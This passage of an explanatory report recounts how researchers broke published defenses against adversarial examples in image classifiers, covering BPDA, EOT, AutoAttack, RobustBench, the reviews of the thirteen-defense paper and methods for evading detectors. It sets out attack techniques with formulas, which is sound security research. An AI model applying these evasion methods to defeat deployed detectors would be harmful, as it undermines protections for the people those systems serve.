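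The lost break was the one against Defense-GAN. The preprint reported a 100% success rate for the reparameterization attack, which used images that the generator could produce. A perfect version of Defense-GAN would have returned those images unchanged and then misclassified them. The actual defense searches imperfectly for a matching image and often returns a slightly different one, which the classifier may label correctly. The attackers therefore built a second attack with BPDA, but it succeeded only 45% of the time. Defense-GAN's remaining robustness came from its poor search, and none of the six complete breaks came from reparameterization.

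Other changes were smaller. For example, the final version reports that thermometer encoding with adversarial training kept 30% accuracy, instead of 20%. Nobody has published an account of what prompted each revision, so it could have been ICML's reviewers, the defenses' designers, or the researchers' own checks.

In slides for an ICML talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Carlini noted that his team had shown its results to the researchers who designed the defenses. The final paper thanks researchers from five of the seven teams whose defenses relied on obfuscated gradients. It also records one reservation from the designers of the input transformations, who thought that rebuilding images from patches might hold up better against an attacker who did not know exactly how the images were rebuilt. Such an attacker belongs to a different threat model, so the reservation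 does not affect the white-box result.

The public replies were mild. WIRED mentioned "some academic back-and-forth" over details and asked several of the designers for comment in March. None of those it quoted defended the original claims. Bo Li, a coauthor of the detector paper, accepted that the attack had exposed problems "we need to take into account" and called such feedback useful. Zachary Lipton, a coauthor of stochastic activation pruning, had not examined the analysis closely but found it plausible that attackers could evade every existing defense. Yang Song, the lead author of PixelDefend, declined to comment because the attack paper was under review. Google also declined to discuss its own paper.

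ICML accepted the paper for an oral presentation and gave it one of two Best Paper Awards. The other went to *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, by Liu and colleagues, and three more papers were runners-up (ICML, 2018). The award notice gives no reasons for the choices.

### The error in one of the breaks

Dhillon and Carlini (2020) reported in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning* that one of the six complete breaks was mistakenly based on tests of a weakened copy of the defense. Guneet Dhillon was the lead author of the defense. Carlini had written the faulty copy and took sole responsibility for it.

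Stochastic activation pruning randomly switches off some of a network's neurons each time it classifies an image. In each layer, the defense makes *r* random draws, and a neuron survives if at least one draw picks it. More active neurons are likelier to survive. If *p<sub>j</sub>* is neuron *j*'s share of the layer's total activity, its chance of surviving is

$$q_j = 1-(1-p_j)^r$$

The designers suggested making as many draws as the layer has neurons. They also averaged the network's output over many runs, since a single run with so many neurons missing is less accurate. Carlini's copy left out the averaging. To match the published accuracy of about 83% on unaltered images, it had to make twice as many draws, which keeps more neurons and makes the defense less random. In a wide layer whose neurons are all equally active, one draw per neuron would switch off about 37% of them, and two would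 switch off about 14%.

The original attack no longer worked against a correct copy of the defense that averaged 100 runs, and the defense kept the accuracy its designers had claimed. Dhillon and Carlini then found a sign of gradient masking. When they tried to make the network output a chosen wrong class, the direct attack succeeded less than half the time even after more than 10,000 steps, while adversarial examples made for the same network without the defense succeeded 70% of the time. They therefore used BPDA in a new way, with the random pruning in the forward pass and the plain network in the backward pass, which reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

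The verdict on the defense therefore did not change, although the published evidence for that verdict had been wrong for more than two years. The erratum gives the corrected result only at a bound of 0.031, about twice the bound that RobustML lists for the designers' claim, so the comparison with that claim is not quite complete. Dhillon and Carlini also warned that BPDA is not a universal solution, because it uses a technically incorrect gradient and often makes an attack less effective.

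A reviewer who ran the attackers' code in 2018 would probably have reproduced their result and missed the mistake. Catching it required comparing the code with the defense paper and asking why one setting had doubled. Dhillon and Carlini wrote that this discrepancy should have revealed the error at the time, and that nobody would have found it if both teams had not released their code. The defense's designers were best placed to notice. It may be a coincidence, but the two results that needed the largest corrections were for Defense-GAN and stochastic activation pruning, the only two defenses with no team member thanked in the final paper.

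### What the paper offered besides the breaks

In slides for a second ICML talk on *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Carlini estimated that the attacks made up only about half of the paper, and spent the talk on the other half, which is advice on testing defenses. The most practical part of it is a list of five signs that a defense is masking its gradients:

- A single-step attack does better than an iterative one. The iterative attack has more chances to improve, so if it does worse, it has probably become stuck.
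- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than a white-box attack, which can use everything the weaker attacker has and more.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change succeeds less than 100% of the time. Without a limit, the attacker could replace a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog.
- Random guessing, with 100,000 or more tries near an image, finds adversarial examples that the gradient-based attack missed.
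- Allowing larger changes does not make the attack succeed more often.

Anyone can check for these signs without inventing a new attack, and a reviewer can look for some of them in a paper's own tables. The Defense-GAN paper, for instance, reported that an attack with no limit on distortion fooled its most vulnerable model only 30% of the time. It presented this as evidence of robustness, but the result showed that the attack was failing. The researchers acknowledged that a defense may show none of these signs and still be weak.

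The paper also recommends counting an image as safe only if every attack fails on it. Suppose one attack fools a network on half of the test images and another fools it on the other half. A designer who reports only the best attack's result will report 50% robust accuracy. But an attacker can try both attacks on each image, so the true figure is 0%.

The researchers also released code for all their attacks and for their copies of the defenses. They had to build many of these copies themselves because complete source code was public for only four of the nine defenses. Later researchers could adapt the attacks to new defenses, and in 2020 a team that included Carlini used BPDA and EOT again when it broke thirteen more.

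### The objection that gradient masking was already known

A reviewer in 2018 could have argued that the paper's main idea was old. Papernot and colleagues had already described gradient masking, and other researchers had shown that it does not remove adversarial examples. Defensive distillation had failed for that reason in 2016. The earlier term does not appear in the preprint's abstract, but in the final abstract obfuscated gradients are "a kind of gradient masking".

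Several of the techniques had precedents too. EOT was a year old. Replacing a non-differentiable step with the identity in the backward pass is known as the straight-through estimator, which researchers had used to train networks since at least 2013. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* introduced this trick as a new attack in its preprint, but the ICML version credited the older method and presented the trick as a special case of BPDA. The new contributions were the general form of BPDA, the use of reparameterization against this type of defense, and the division into three types.

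Carlini prepared a slide for the ICML talk to answer the objection, arguing that if this were just gradient masking, seven of the nine defenses would not have relied on it. This is a weak argument for novelty, because researchers can repeat a known mistake many times without making it new. The distinction between learned and designed masking is more substantial, but a little blurry, since thermometer encoding's shattered gradients were accidental.

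The same slide supports a much better case for significance. By early 2018, designers knew that they should test against strong iterative attacks, and many had done so. Their defenses still passed because the gradients were useless, and neither the designers nor ICLR's reviewers had noticed. They knew the term "gradient masking" but did not recognize the problem in a new form. Battista Biggio, a researcher at the University of Cagliari who was not involved in the study, told WIRED that machine learning lacked "a methodological approach to evaluate security", which the paper partly supplied.

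ICML has not published the reviews or the committee's reasoning, so any explanation of the award is inference. The timing must have helped, as the targets were new papers from a leading conference, some of them from Google and Stanford. The number of defenses examined probably helped too, because seven failures out of nine suggest a problem with how the whole field tests its work, whereas an attack on one or two can suggest only that their designers were careless. Adversarial training also survived, which gave readers something to build on.

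Breadth is unlikely to be the whole explanation. In 2017, Carlini and Wagner had broken ten detectors and also given advice on evaluation, but they published the result at a workshop, apparently without trying a larger venue. In April 2018, Athalye and Carlini (2018) used existing techniques to break two defenses from a leading computer vision conference and presented the work as a short note, *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*. Unlike both, the ICML paper gave one explanation for most of its breaks, along with techniques that others could use on future defenses. Reviewers could cite BPDA for technical novelty and the seven failures for significance. The attack on distillation, which Euro S&P rejected before IEEE S&P published it in 2017, had also offered a reusable tool, but it broke only one defense.

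## Thirteen defenses broken at NeurIPS 2020, with the reviews in public

By 2020, nearly everyone who published a defense had first tried to break it with an adaptive attack, up from about a third in 2018 and almost none in 2017. Those estimates come from *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, in which Florian Tramèr, Nicholas Carlini, Wieland Brendel, and Aleksander Mądry broke thirteen recent defenses anyway, almost entirely with known techniques. NeurIPS accepted the paper and published its reviews. One reviewer objected that the problem was "not new" and neither were the attacks.

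### How the team chose the defenses

ICLR, ICML, or NeurIPS had accepted all thirteen defenses, so reviewers had already judged each one sound. The team reported on every defense it picked, so the results don't leave out any that held up. But it picked defenses to illustrate different ideas, and when it expected two to fail in the same way, it kept only one. The thirteen are therefore not a random sample, and nobody can use them to estimate what share of all published defenses would fail.

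In *Are adversarial example defenses improving?*, a blog post about the project, Carlini (2020) counted three papers that had not tried an adaptive attack; the other ten had. The distinction is not sharp. The EMPIR paper, one of the three, had at least adjusted its gradients to suit the defense. The mixup inference paper, one of the ten, had only averaged the images that several ordinary attacks produced.

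All thirteen defense teams had published their code or supplied it on request, compared with four of nine in the 2018 study. Tramèr and colleagues contacted every team before submitting their paper, and twelve replied and confirmed that the attacks worked.

### A defense that destroys gradients

Xiao, Zhong and Zheng (2019), in *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All*, set out to leave an attacker without a usable gradient. In most networks, each layer applies a simple function called ReLU, which replaces negative outputs with zero. Xiao and colleagues replaced it with a function that keeps the *k* largest outputs of the layer and sets all the others to zero:

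$$\phi_k(y)_j = \begin{cases} y_j & \text{if } y_j \text{ is among the } k \text{ largest entries of } y \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose a layer outputs 0.90, 0.52, 0.51, and 0.10, and *k* is 2, so the layer keeps the first two values. If a tiny change to the image swaps the second and third values, the layer keeps the third neuron instead of the second. The next layer gives that neuron different weights, so the next layer's output jumps. The researchers proved that in a wide enough layer with random weights, even a small change to the input almost always changes which neurons the layer keeps. Training still works because jumps are rarer when the weights change than when the image does, and a jump for one image hardly affects the loss summed over all images.

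These are shattered gradients, in the 2018 ICML paper's terms. Xiao and colleagues knew that paper and argued that their method differed because it made the gradient "undefined" instead of hiding it. They knew of no smooth function that an attacker could substitute using BPDA, and they expected the errors of any substitute to build up from layer to layer. They also checked for one sign of gradient masking and did not find it, because attacks that used the network's gradients did better than attacks that did not.

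They reported that on CIFAR-10, with a perturbation bound of 0.031, keeping a tenth of each layer's outputs raised the robust accuracy of an ordinary network from 0% to 13.1%, and that of an adversarially trained network from 43.6% to 50.7%.

Tramèr and colleagues got around the jumps by looking at a larger area. A staircase has no useful slope at any single point, since each step is flat and each edge is vertical, but anyone who compares the bottom with the top can tell which way is up. The attackers therefore measured the loss on 20,000 slightly altered copies of the image and estimated an average slope from the differences. In its standard form, with random changes δ<sub>1</sub> to δ<sub>*n*</sub> of standard deviation σ, such an estimate is

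$$\nabla_x\,\mathbb{E}_{\delta}\big[L(x+\delta)\big] \approx \frac{1}{n\sigma^2}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(L(x+\delta_i)-L(x)\big)\,\delta_i$$

The estimate moves toward changes that raise the loss and away from changes that lower it. This is close to EOT, except that the attacker has to supply the randomness because the defense contains none.

The attackers then ran ordinary PGD for 100 steps with these estimates, which is simple but slow because it takes about two million runs of the network per image. Accuracy fell from 50.0% (their figure for the original result) to 0.16%. Adversarial training alone had kept accuracy at 43.6% in the designers' own tests, so adding k-winners-take-all had made the network much less robust, as adding thermometer encoding had in 2018.

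### A detector that adds noise

Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *The Odds are Odd*, tried to detect adversarial images by adding random noise to them. Suppose an attacker has altered a photograph of a cat so that a network labels it "dog". They found that such an image sits in a narrow cone surrounded by images the network still labels "cat". Noise tends to push it out of the cone, which moves the network's scores back toward "cat". Adding noise to a genuine dog photograph tends not to move the scores in any particular direction.

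Their test measures this movement. If *y* is the class the network chose, *z* is another class, η is the noise, and *f* stands for the logits, the test computes

$$g_{y,z}(x,\eta) = \big[f_z(x+\eta)-f_y(x+\eta)\big]-\big[f_z(x)-f_y(x)\big]$$

A large positive value means noise has made *z* more plausible relative to *y*. The detector averages the value over many draws of noise, standardizes the average for each pair of classes, and flags the image if the result for any class *z* exceeds a threshold. It can also relabel the image as the class whose result exceeds its threshold by the most.

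Against standard PGD on CIFAR-10, the best network detected 99.1% of adversarial images and wrongly flagged 0.2% of clean ones. Roth and colleagues then tried an adaptive attack that averaged its gradients over 100 noisy copies of the image. Detection fell to 71.4%, and false alarms rose to 4.5%. After relabeling, the network classified only 56.0% of the attacked images correctly. Because more than a quarter of the attacked images evaded detection, these results do not support the statement in the paper's introduction that "even an adversary aware of the defense cannot evade our detector".

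The remaining robustness came from a poor choice of target. The Carlini–Wagner attack searches for the smallest change that works, so its images barely cross into the wrong class, and noise easily pushes them back. PGD, by contrast, tends to produce images that resist noise better than clean ones do. The detector can catch both because neither responds to noise the way clean images do.

Tramèr and colleagues therefore told the attack to imitate one. They picked a clean image *x*\* from another class and searched for an altered version *x*′ of the original *x* with the same logits:

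$$\min_{x'}\ \|z(x')-z(x^*)\|_2^2 \quad\text{such that}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

Here *z* is the full list of logits. With a bound of 0.031, this attack reduced accuracy to 17%, and averaging over the noise with EOT reduced it to 0%. The attack technique, called feature adversaries, dates from 2016, and Roth and colleagues had cited the paper that introduced it.

A way around the detector was also already public. Hosseini, Kannan and Poovendran published it in *Are Odds Really Odd?* in July 2019, about half a year before Tramèr's team released its preprint. According to *Beware the Black-Box* (2020), the general lesson is that designers wrongly expect a test built for certain adversarial examples to work on all of them.

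### The other eleven defenses

The remaining attacks are similar. Each is simpler than the designers' own adaptive attack, where they had one, and most use gradient descent on a better-chosen loss. Unless marked otherwise, results are robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, and bounds are the largest change allowed to any pixel.

| Defense | What the attackers did | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Generative classifiers: combine several random models and reject unusual scores | Targeted the one loss term (of four) that mattered, and imitated clean scores | 1% at 0.031 |
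| Sparse Fourier transform: compresses images to undo changes to a few pixels | Attacked the compression and the classifier together | Median of 14.8 changed pixels, against 15 for an undefended network |
| Max-Mahalanobis loss: trains the network with a different loss | Attacked that loss instead of the usual one | Under 0.5% at 0.031 |
| Error-correcting codes: many two-way classifiers vote | Removed steps that made gradients unreliable, and tried several target classes | 57% fell to 5% at 0.031 |
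| Ensemble diversity: trains several networks to disagree | Took longer steps and more of them, restarted, then used a newer attack | 48% fell to 0% at 0.01 |
| EMPIR: three networks of different numerical precision vote | Averaged the networks' probabilities | 1.5% at 0.031 (designers reported 13.5% at 0.1) |
| Temporal dependency: checks that part of a recording gives the same transcript as the whole | Corrected the loss for the partial transcript | 100% attack success, with a median change of 46 units against 41 for an undefended model |
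| Mixup inference: blends each image with random others | Averaged gradients over the blends | 57% fell to 43.9%, with adversarial training |
| ME-Net: discards random pixels and rebuilds the image | Added averaging to the designers' BPDA attack | 15% at 0.031 |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training: uses one detector per class | Fooled only the detector that mattered | 30% fell to 11% at 0.031 |
| Turning a Weakness into a Strength: tests each image for two properties of clean images | Built images with both properties | Under 1%, with none detected |

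Small changes to an attack were sometimes enough to break a defense, as with ensemble diversity. Its designers had tested it using PGD with 10 steps, each a tenth of the perturbation bound. At that step size, a pixel that starts at its original value can reach the edge of the allowed range only if every step goes in the same direction. Tripling the step size cut accuracy from 48% to 26%. Running 250 steps cut it further to 10%, and repeating the attack three times cut it to 7%.

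The designers of asymmetrical adversarial training made a subtler mistake. Their defense uses a classifier to choose a label and then runs only the detector for that label, but they tested it with an attack designed to fool all the detectors at once. The attack could therefore pass over an image that would have beaten the defense in favor of one that did not. Tramèr and colleagues call the attack's loss function inconsistent, because even optimizing it perfectly may not produce a successful attack.

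Not every defense lost all its accuracy under attack. ME-Net kept 15%, and removing its preprocessing did not lower the figure, which suggests that the network had learned some robustness. Mixup inference kept 43.9%, but adversarial training alone gave 42.5%, so the blending added almost nothing.

### What the three reviewers wrote

All three reviewers of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* accepted that the results were correct but disagreed about what else the paper needed.

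Reviewer 1 asked whether the team could turn the failures it had found into a set of automatic attacks, since designers might accidentally or deliberately ignore advice to build strong adaptive attacks. The reviewer pointed to AutoAttack, a fixed collection of attacks that two other researchers had published that year, and asked why the team had not simply used attacks that query the model without gradients.

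The team replied that AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all with 19% accuracy, while the team's own attack left it with almost none. AutoAttack also did worse on ME-Net and could not run on the five detectors among the thirteen defenses or on speech recognition. Gradient-free attacks often fail against randomized defenses. The team added that anyone could defeat a fixed set of attacks by adding a gradient-masking step to a defense that already resists the gradient-free ones. Reviewer 1 found most of this convincing and asked for more detailed advice on each kind of failure.

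Later work partly vindicated the reviewer. In *Automated Discovery of Adaptive Attacks on Adversarial Defenses*, Yao, Bielik and colleagues (2021) broke adaptive attacks into reusable parts and had a program search for combinations that worked against a given defense. They tested the program on 24 defenses. On 10 models, it found between 3.0% and 50.8% more adversarial examples than AutoAttack, and on the others its attacks were about as strong or slightly stronger. So software can do some of the adapting, although a designer could still invent a defense that needs a part the program lacks.

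Reviewer 2, who claimed a long publication record in security, liked the paper because it showed "the low quality of adversarial ML defense publications that are accepted". But the reviewer wanted a precise threat model for each defense, stating whether the attacker sees the gradients, the scores, only the final label, or some of the training data. The team apologized for the lack of clarity and explained that all thirteen defenses were claimed to resist an attacker with full access, and that every attack stayed within the original bounds. Reviewer 2 was not satisfied, and wrote that "white box" means something different to security researchers. Citing *Beware the Black-Box*, the reviewer argued that an attacker who sees only labels can in some ways be more powerful than one who sees gradients.

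This was a fair complaint about the writing, but it does not weaken the breaks. An attacker with the full model can compute its gradients, scores, and labels, so full access covers every case on the reviewer's list except training data. More detail might have made the paper look stronger. For example, the attack on k-winners-take-all uses only the network's outputs, so in principle it would also work without access to the network's internals, given millions of queries.

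Reviewer 3 raised the objection about novelty. The reviewer praised the writing, called the evaluation of defenses "a burning issue", and thought the paper's classification of attack strategies seemed new. But the reviewer's "main issue" was the significance of the contribution, because earlier papers had already shown that defenses fail against stronger attacks, and the team had broken most of the thirteen with EOT, BPDA, or better settings for PGD. The reviewer suggested dropping some defenses to make room for a full analysis of the most interesting ones, and asked how many of the thirteen needed a carefully adapted attack.

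### The novelty objection and the team's reply

Reviewer 3's argument has four steps:

1. Researchers already knew that published defenses often fail against attacks stronger than those their designers tried.
2. They already had published advice on how to test a defense.
3. The thirteen attacks use techniques from earlier papers.
4. A paper that finds a known problem, with known techniques, after others have given the advice, contributes little.

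The team agreed that the techniques were old. If anything, the reviewer had given the paper too much credit for novelty, since one of the "new tricks" the reviewer praised was the multi-targeted attack, which the paper credits to researchers at another laboratory. This attack tries each wrong class in turn and keeps the best result.

Whether the problem was already known depends on how narrowly one describes it. Researchers in the field knew that a defense might fail if its designers had not tried to break it. Most of the 2018 defenses had failed in that way, and the obvious remedy was for designers to run adaptive attacks. By 2020 they were doing so, but nobody had checked systematically whether it had worked. Carlini, one of the leading experts on the question, had expected to find that defenses had "undeniably" improved. The result surprised him, which makes it hard to dismiss as already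 known.

Carlini's post also contains the best evidence for the reviewer's side. Carlini wrote that the thirteen defenses had failed in basically the same ways as earlier ones, and that there was no "new deep lesson" in how they broke. A reader hoping to learn something new about neural networks would have been disappointed.

The team answered the claim that old techniques make a weak paper by calling them "a strength rather than a weakness". If the team had broken all thirteen defenses with a new attack, readers could have concluded that the designers had done their best with the tools available in 2019, and that future designers only needed to add the new attack to their tests. But the team used tools that the designers already had, so the designers must have used them badly or not at all, which makes evaluation practice the problem.

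I find no good answer to this argument as far as it goes.

It has one small exception. The attack that lowered the ensemble diversity defense's accuracy from 7% to 0% did not exist when that defense appeared, but plain PGD had caused nearly all of the drop by lowering accuracy to 7%.

The reply leaves other questions open, because a technique can be published without most people being able to use it well. The attackers were four specialists, and Carlini reports that the work took them two months. If the designers lacked skill rather than tools, written examples may help them, and the team described its failed attempts and its reasoning as well as the final attacks. But the team did not test whether reading such descriptions helps designers evaluate their own defenses.

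The argument is also weaker for later papers. Once researchers know that designers misuse the available tools, a second paper that breaks thirteen more defenses with the same tools adds less, unless those defenses are important in themselves or practice has changed since the first. The reply gives no guidance on when such papers would stop being worth publishing.

The team also did not fully answer how many defenses needed a carefully adapted attack. In its response, it explained why AutoAttack would fail or fall short on eight of the thirteen: the five detectors, the sparse Fourier transform, k-winners-take-all, and ME-Net. It did not discuss the other five, which include ensemble diversity, a defense that PGD with better settings was almost enough to break.

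### The decision

The meta-review of *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* is a few sentences long. The area chair described the original reviews as mixed, with concerns about the choice of defenses and the analysis of the results. After several rounds of discussion and a good author response, the reviewers tended to agree that the paper "has its value although being not perfect", and the area chair recommended acceptance.

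The area chair did not mention novelty, so it is unclear how much the "strength" argument mattered. In a final comment, Reviewer 3 wrote that the team had answered the concerns about related work and automated attacks, but neither repeated nor withdrew the complaint about old techniques. The published reviews do not include scores that might show whether the reviewer had changed their mind.

The final paper's conclusion compares its results with AutoAttack's, but the paper still has no separate section on related work. It also keeps all thirteen defenses and leaves the full analyses in an appendix, although two reviewers had complained that the most interesting material was there. The team presented *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* in a poster session on 9 December 2020.

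### Why reviewers had accepted the defenses

Thirteen sets of reviewers had approved defenses that did not work as claimed. In a February 2020 post, written before NeurIPS reviewed the attack paper, Carlini offered three explanations for this and made one complaint.

First, testing a defense is hard, especially for people trained in machine learning who are not used to thinking like an attacker. Second, too few reviewers know how to check such tests. Carlini estimates that each recent ICLR, ICML, and NeurIPS received between 50 and 100 submissions proposing defenses. Suppose that a conference receives 75, all of them flawed, and that half of its reviewers could spot the flaws. If each paper gets three reviewers at random, about nine papers will have no reviewer who could spot the flaws, and a few of those will get in by luck.

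The paper on error-correcting codes suggests that this happens. It reported nearly 40% accuracy when an attacker could change every pixel by up to 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1. Such an attacker can turn every image into the same gray rectangle. A classifier has to give that rectangle a single label, which on CIFAR-10 is right for one image in ten. The true robust accuracy therefore could not have exceeded 10%, and a reviewer could have worked this out without running any code.

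Carlini's third explanation is that designers gain nothing by testing their own work thoroughly. Someone who spends six months on a defense and then breaks it has a negative result, which conferences rarely accept. Strong attacks take time, and people with limited time tend to spend it on work that could help them publish. Carlini does not accuse anyone of running a weak test on purpose.

Carlini complains that reviewers seem to accept a defense only if it claims to work under every threat model, preferably with very high accuracy, and that they reject good papers that make narrower claims. Since almost any sweeping claim in this field is false, such reviewers would be selecting for broken defenses.

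Carlini presents this as an impression and names no rejected papers. The thirteen defenses fit it only in part. All of them made the strong claim that they resist an attacker with full access, but each was limited to particular kinds of changes. The sparse Fourier transform, for example, covered only changes to a small number of pixels. *The Odds are Odd* fits the complaint better, because it makes a sweeping claim about undetectable evasion in the introduction and reports a much more modest result several pages later. Carlini would rather see conferences accept incremental defenses with careful tests, but admits to having no solution to the wider problem.

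## Attacks published as methods, standard tests and benchmarks

Some papers that broke defenses presented the breaks mainly as evidence for something other researchers could reuse, such as a new attack or an automatic test. ICML, NeurIPS and ICLR have all published such papers since 2020. A reusable attack or test gives reviewers a technical contribution to cite. It can also help people who design or review defenses but lack the skills to attack them.

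### AutoAttack

The first remedy was a set of guidelines, *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, which nine researchers posted in 2019 for both reviewers and designers of defenses. The nine included Carlini and Athalye, as well as Papernot and Goodfellow, who had each helped design a defense that Carlini and others broke.

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that even designers who tried to follow the guidelines could get their tests wrong. They blamed the need to tune an attack's settings by hand for every new defense. Their answer was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks with fixed settings:

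1. Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size, with cross-entropy, the usual training loss.
2. Auto-PGD with a new loss, aimed at nine wrong classes in turn.
3. FAB, which looks for the smallest change that alters the label, also aimed at nine classes.
4. Square Attack, a random search that uses the network's scores but not its gradients, with a limit of 5,000 queries.

An image counts as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail on it. Croce and Hein introduced the first two in this paper and had earlier helped develop the other two.

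Ordinary PGD moves each pixel by the same distance at every step, and a poor choice of distance can ruin the attack. Auto-PGD starts with a step of 2ε, the full width of a pixel's allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, it checks its progress after steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It halves the step size if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the step size did not change at the last checkpoint and the best loss has not improved since. After halving, the search resumes from the best image found so far. These changes alone helped only a little. Across 43 models, Auto-PGD with cross-entropy left an average robust accuracy of 54.00%, compared with 54.84% for the best fixed-step version.

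The new loss mattered more on some defenses. Cross-entropy works badly on networks with very large logits, as the attack on defensive distillation had shown. The Difference of Logits Ratio (DLR) loss divides one gap between logits by another, so their overall size cancels out:

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{z_{\text{rival}}-z_{\text{correct}}}{z_{(1)}-z_{(3)}}$$

The numerator subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest logit of any other class. The denominator subtracts the third-largest logit, *z*<sub>(3)</sub>, from the largest, *z*<sub>(1)</sub>. Suppose the correct class scores 10 and the next two score 6 and 2. The loss is −4/8, or −0.5. Multiplying every logit by 100 gives −400/800, which is still −0.5. (AutoAttack uses a slightly modified version that aims at a chosen wrong class.) Carlini and Wagner's 2016 logit loss avoids softmax, but it would change from −4 to −400 in this example,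 so a defense could still distort it by scaling the logits.

Croce and Hein tested AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers published at leading conferences. Of the 49 models without random components, 48 had lower robust accuracy than their designers had reported. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. One MNIST defense fell from 64.25% to 0%. The remaining model scored 0.03 points higher than reported, and its designers had tested it using PGD with 180 restarts. For randomized defenses, accuracy dropped by more than 10 points in seven of nine tests.

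Most of the drops were small, however. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training on CIFAR-10 fell from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the best defenses were variants of it. Several defenses that had been reported to beat it turned out to be much weaker.

Running several attacks can reveal failures that a single attack misses. One CIFAR-10 model kept 89% accuracy against Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss but 0% against the same algorithm with the DLR loss. Croce and Hein wanted AutoAttack to become the minimum test for any new defense, though they did not present it as the strongest possible attack.

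### RobustBench and the limits of a fixed test

AutoAttack soon became the standard test on a public leaderboard. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020) introduced *RobustBench* to rank defenses under the same conditions instead of relying on each designer's own numbers. They run AutoAttack themselves on every model that designers supply, and had run more than 120 evaluations by the time NeurIPS published the paper in 2021. Designers can also let others download their models, so the collection serves as a test set for new attacks. For example, *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) describes a program that assembles its own combinations from AutoAttack's components, and uses RobustBench as the testbed.

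The leaderboard excludes networks whose gradients are generally zero, networks that make random choices, and networks that run an optimization loop before classifying. These exclusions closely match the three types of obfuscated gradients that Athalye, Carlini and Wagner described in 2018, so the 2018 breaks in effect became entry rules. Croce and colleagues cite thermometer encoding as an example of the first type. They argue that the excluded defenses usually just make attacks harder to run, and that no standard test works reliably on them.

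Even a defense that meets the rules can fool a fixed test. The k-winners-take-all defense had a reported robust accuracy of 52.4%. AutoAttack's components did very differently on it:

| Attack | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| FAB | 79.3% (the same as with no attack) |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 40.0% |
| Auto-PGD, DLR loss | 32.3% |
| Square Attack | 20.4% |
| All four combined | 18.5% |
| Square Attack with 30 restarts | 7.4% |

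The first five figures come from Croce and Hein and the last from Croce and colleagues. Square Attack does not use gradients, yet it did best, which the 2019 guidelines list as a sign of a flawed test. AutoAttack now prints a warning whenever Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points below what the gradient-based attacks reached. In 2021, this model was the only one on the leaderboard with that flag.

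The leaderboard also has a column for each defense's robust accuracy under the best known attack, and anyone may submit a lower figure. Researchers can therefore record a break of a single defense even if no conference would publish it. Designers also have less reason to tune a defense to AutoAttack alone, since a custom attack may later replace the score.

*Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) objects to the benchmark's threat model, specifically the standard perturbation bound of 8/255 (about 0.031) on CIFAR-10. At that size, simple detectors catch AutoAttack's images almost every time, so the attack would rarely succeed in practice. However, unlike the attacks that broke ten detectors in 2017, AutoAttack is not designed to avoid detection, so the finding does not show that detectors would stop an attacker who tried to evade them.

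### Satisfying a classifier and a detector at once

Detectors were an obvious gap in automatic testing. An attacker has to make the classifier choose a wrong label and keep the detector quiet, and progress on one often costs progress on the other. The usual approach was to add the two losses together:

$$\min_{x'}\ L(x') + \lambda\, g(x')\quad\text{such that}\quad \|x'-x\|_\infty\le\epsilon$$

*L* is low when the network outputs the attacker's chosen wrong class, and *g* is the detector's score, which is below zero when the detector accepts the image. The number λ sets the balance between them. If λ is too large, the search may keep lowering a detector score that is already low enough while the classifier still gives the correct answer. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021) call this "perturbation waste" in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient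 Descent*. There may be no single good λ, because the right balance can change during the search.

Their simpler attack, selective gradient descent, drops λ. If the network does not yet output the chosen class, the attack takes a step to lower *L*. Otherwise it takes a step to lower *g*. The attacker therefore never works on a condition the image already satisfies, but a step on one loss may still undo the last step on the other.

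Orthogonal projected gradient descent deals with that problem by removing the part of one gradient that lies along the other. For a step on the classifier, the attack uses

$$v = \nabla L - \frac{\nabla L\cdot\nabla g}{\|\nabla g\|^2}\,\nabla g$$

In an image with two pixels, the gradient of *L* might be (3, 1) and the gradient of *g* (−2, 0). An ordinary attack moves against the gradient of *L*, say by (−0.03, −0.01), which lowers *L* by 0.10 but raises the detector's score by 0.06. The formula gives *v* = (0, 1), so the new attack moves by (0, −0.01) instead. This lowers *L* by only 0.01 but leaves the detector's score unchanged. For a step on the detector, the two gradients swap roles. In a real network, the gradients change as the image changes, so a step on one score leaves the other nearly unchanged only if the step is small.

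The team tested the attacks on four detectors that nobody had fully broken, with full access to both the classifier and the detector. The table gives the share of attempts in which the classifier output the attacker's target class and the detector did not flag the image. The new results are for the better of the two attacks, with the detector's threshold set so that it wrongly flags 5% of clean images.

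| Detector and venue | What it checks | Earlier result | New result at 0.01 | New result at 0.031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypots, CCS 2020 | Traces of weaknesses planted to attract attackers | 2% | 100% | 100% |
| Dense layer analysis, Euro S&P 2020 | Activity inside the network | 13%, with 20% false alarms | 83% | 100% |
| Sensitivity inconsistency, AAAI 2021 | Disagreement with a second network that sees a transformed image | 9% | 93% | 100% |
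| Steganalysis, CVPR 2019 | Relations between neighboring pixels | 3% | 99% | 100% |

All four classifiers had 0% accuracy at the larger bound, and the detectors caught none of the attacked images. The designers of the first two detectors confirmed that the adversarial images worked. The evidence against the steganalysis detector is a little weaker, because Bryniarski and colleagues rebuilt it with a small neural network in place of the original classifier and did not test its richer set of image features.

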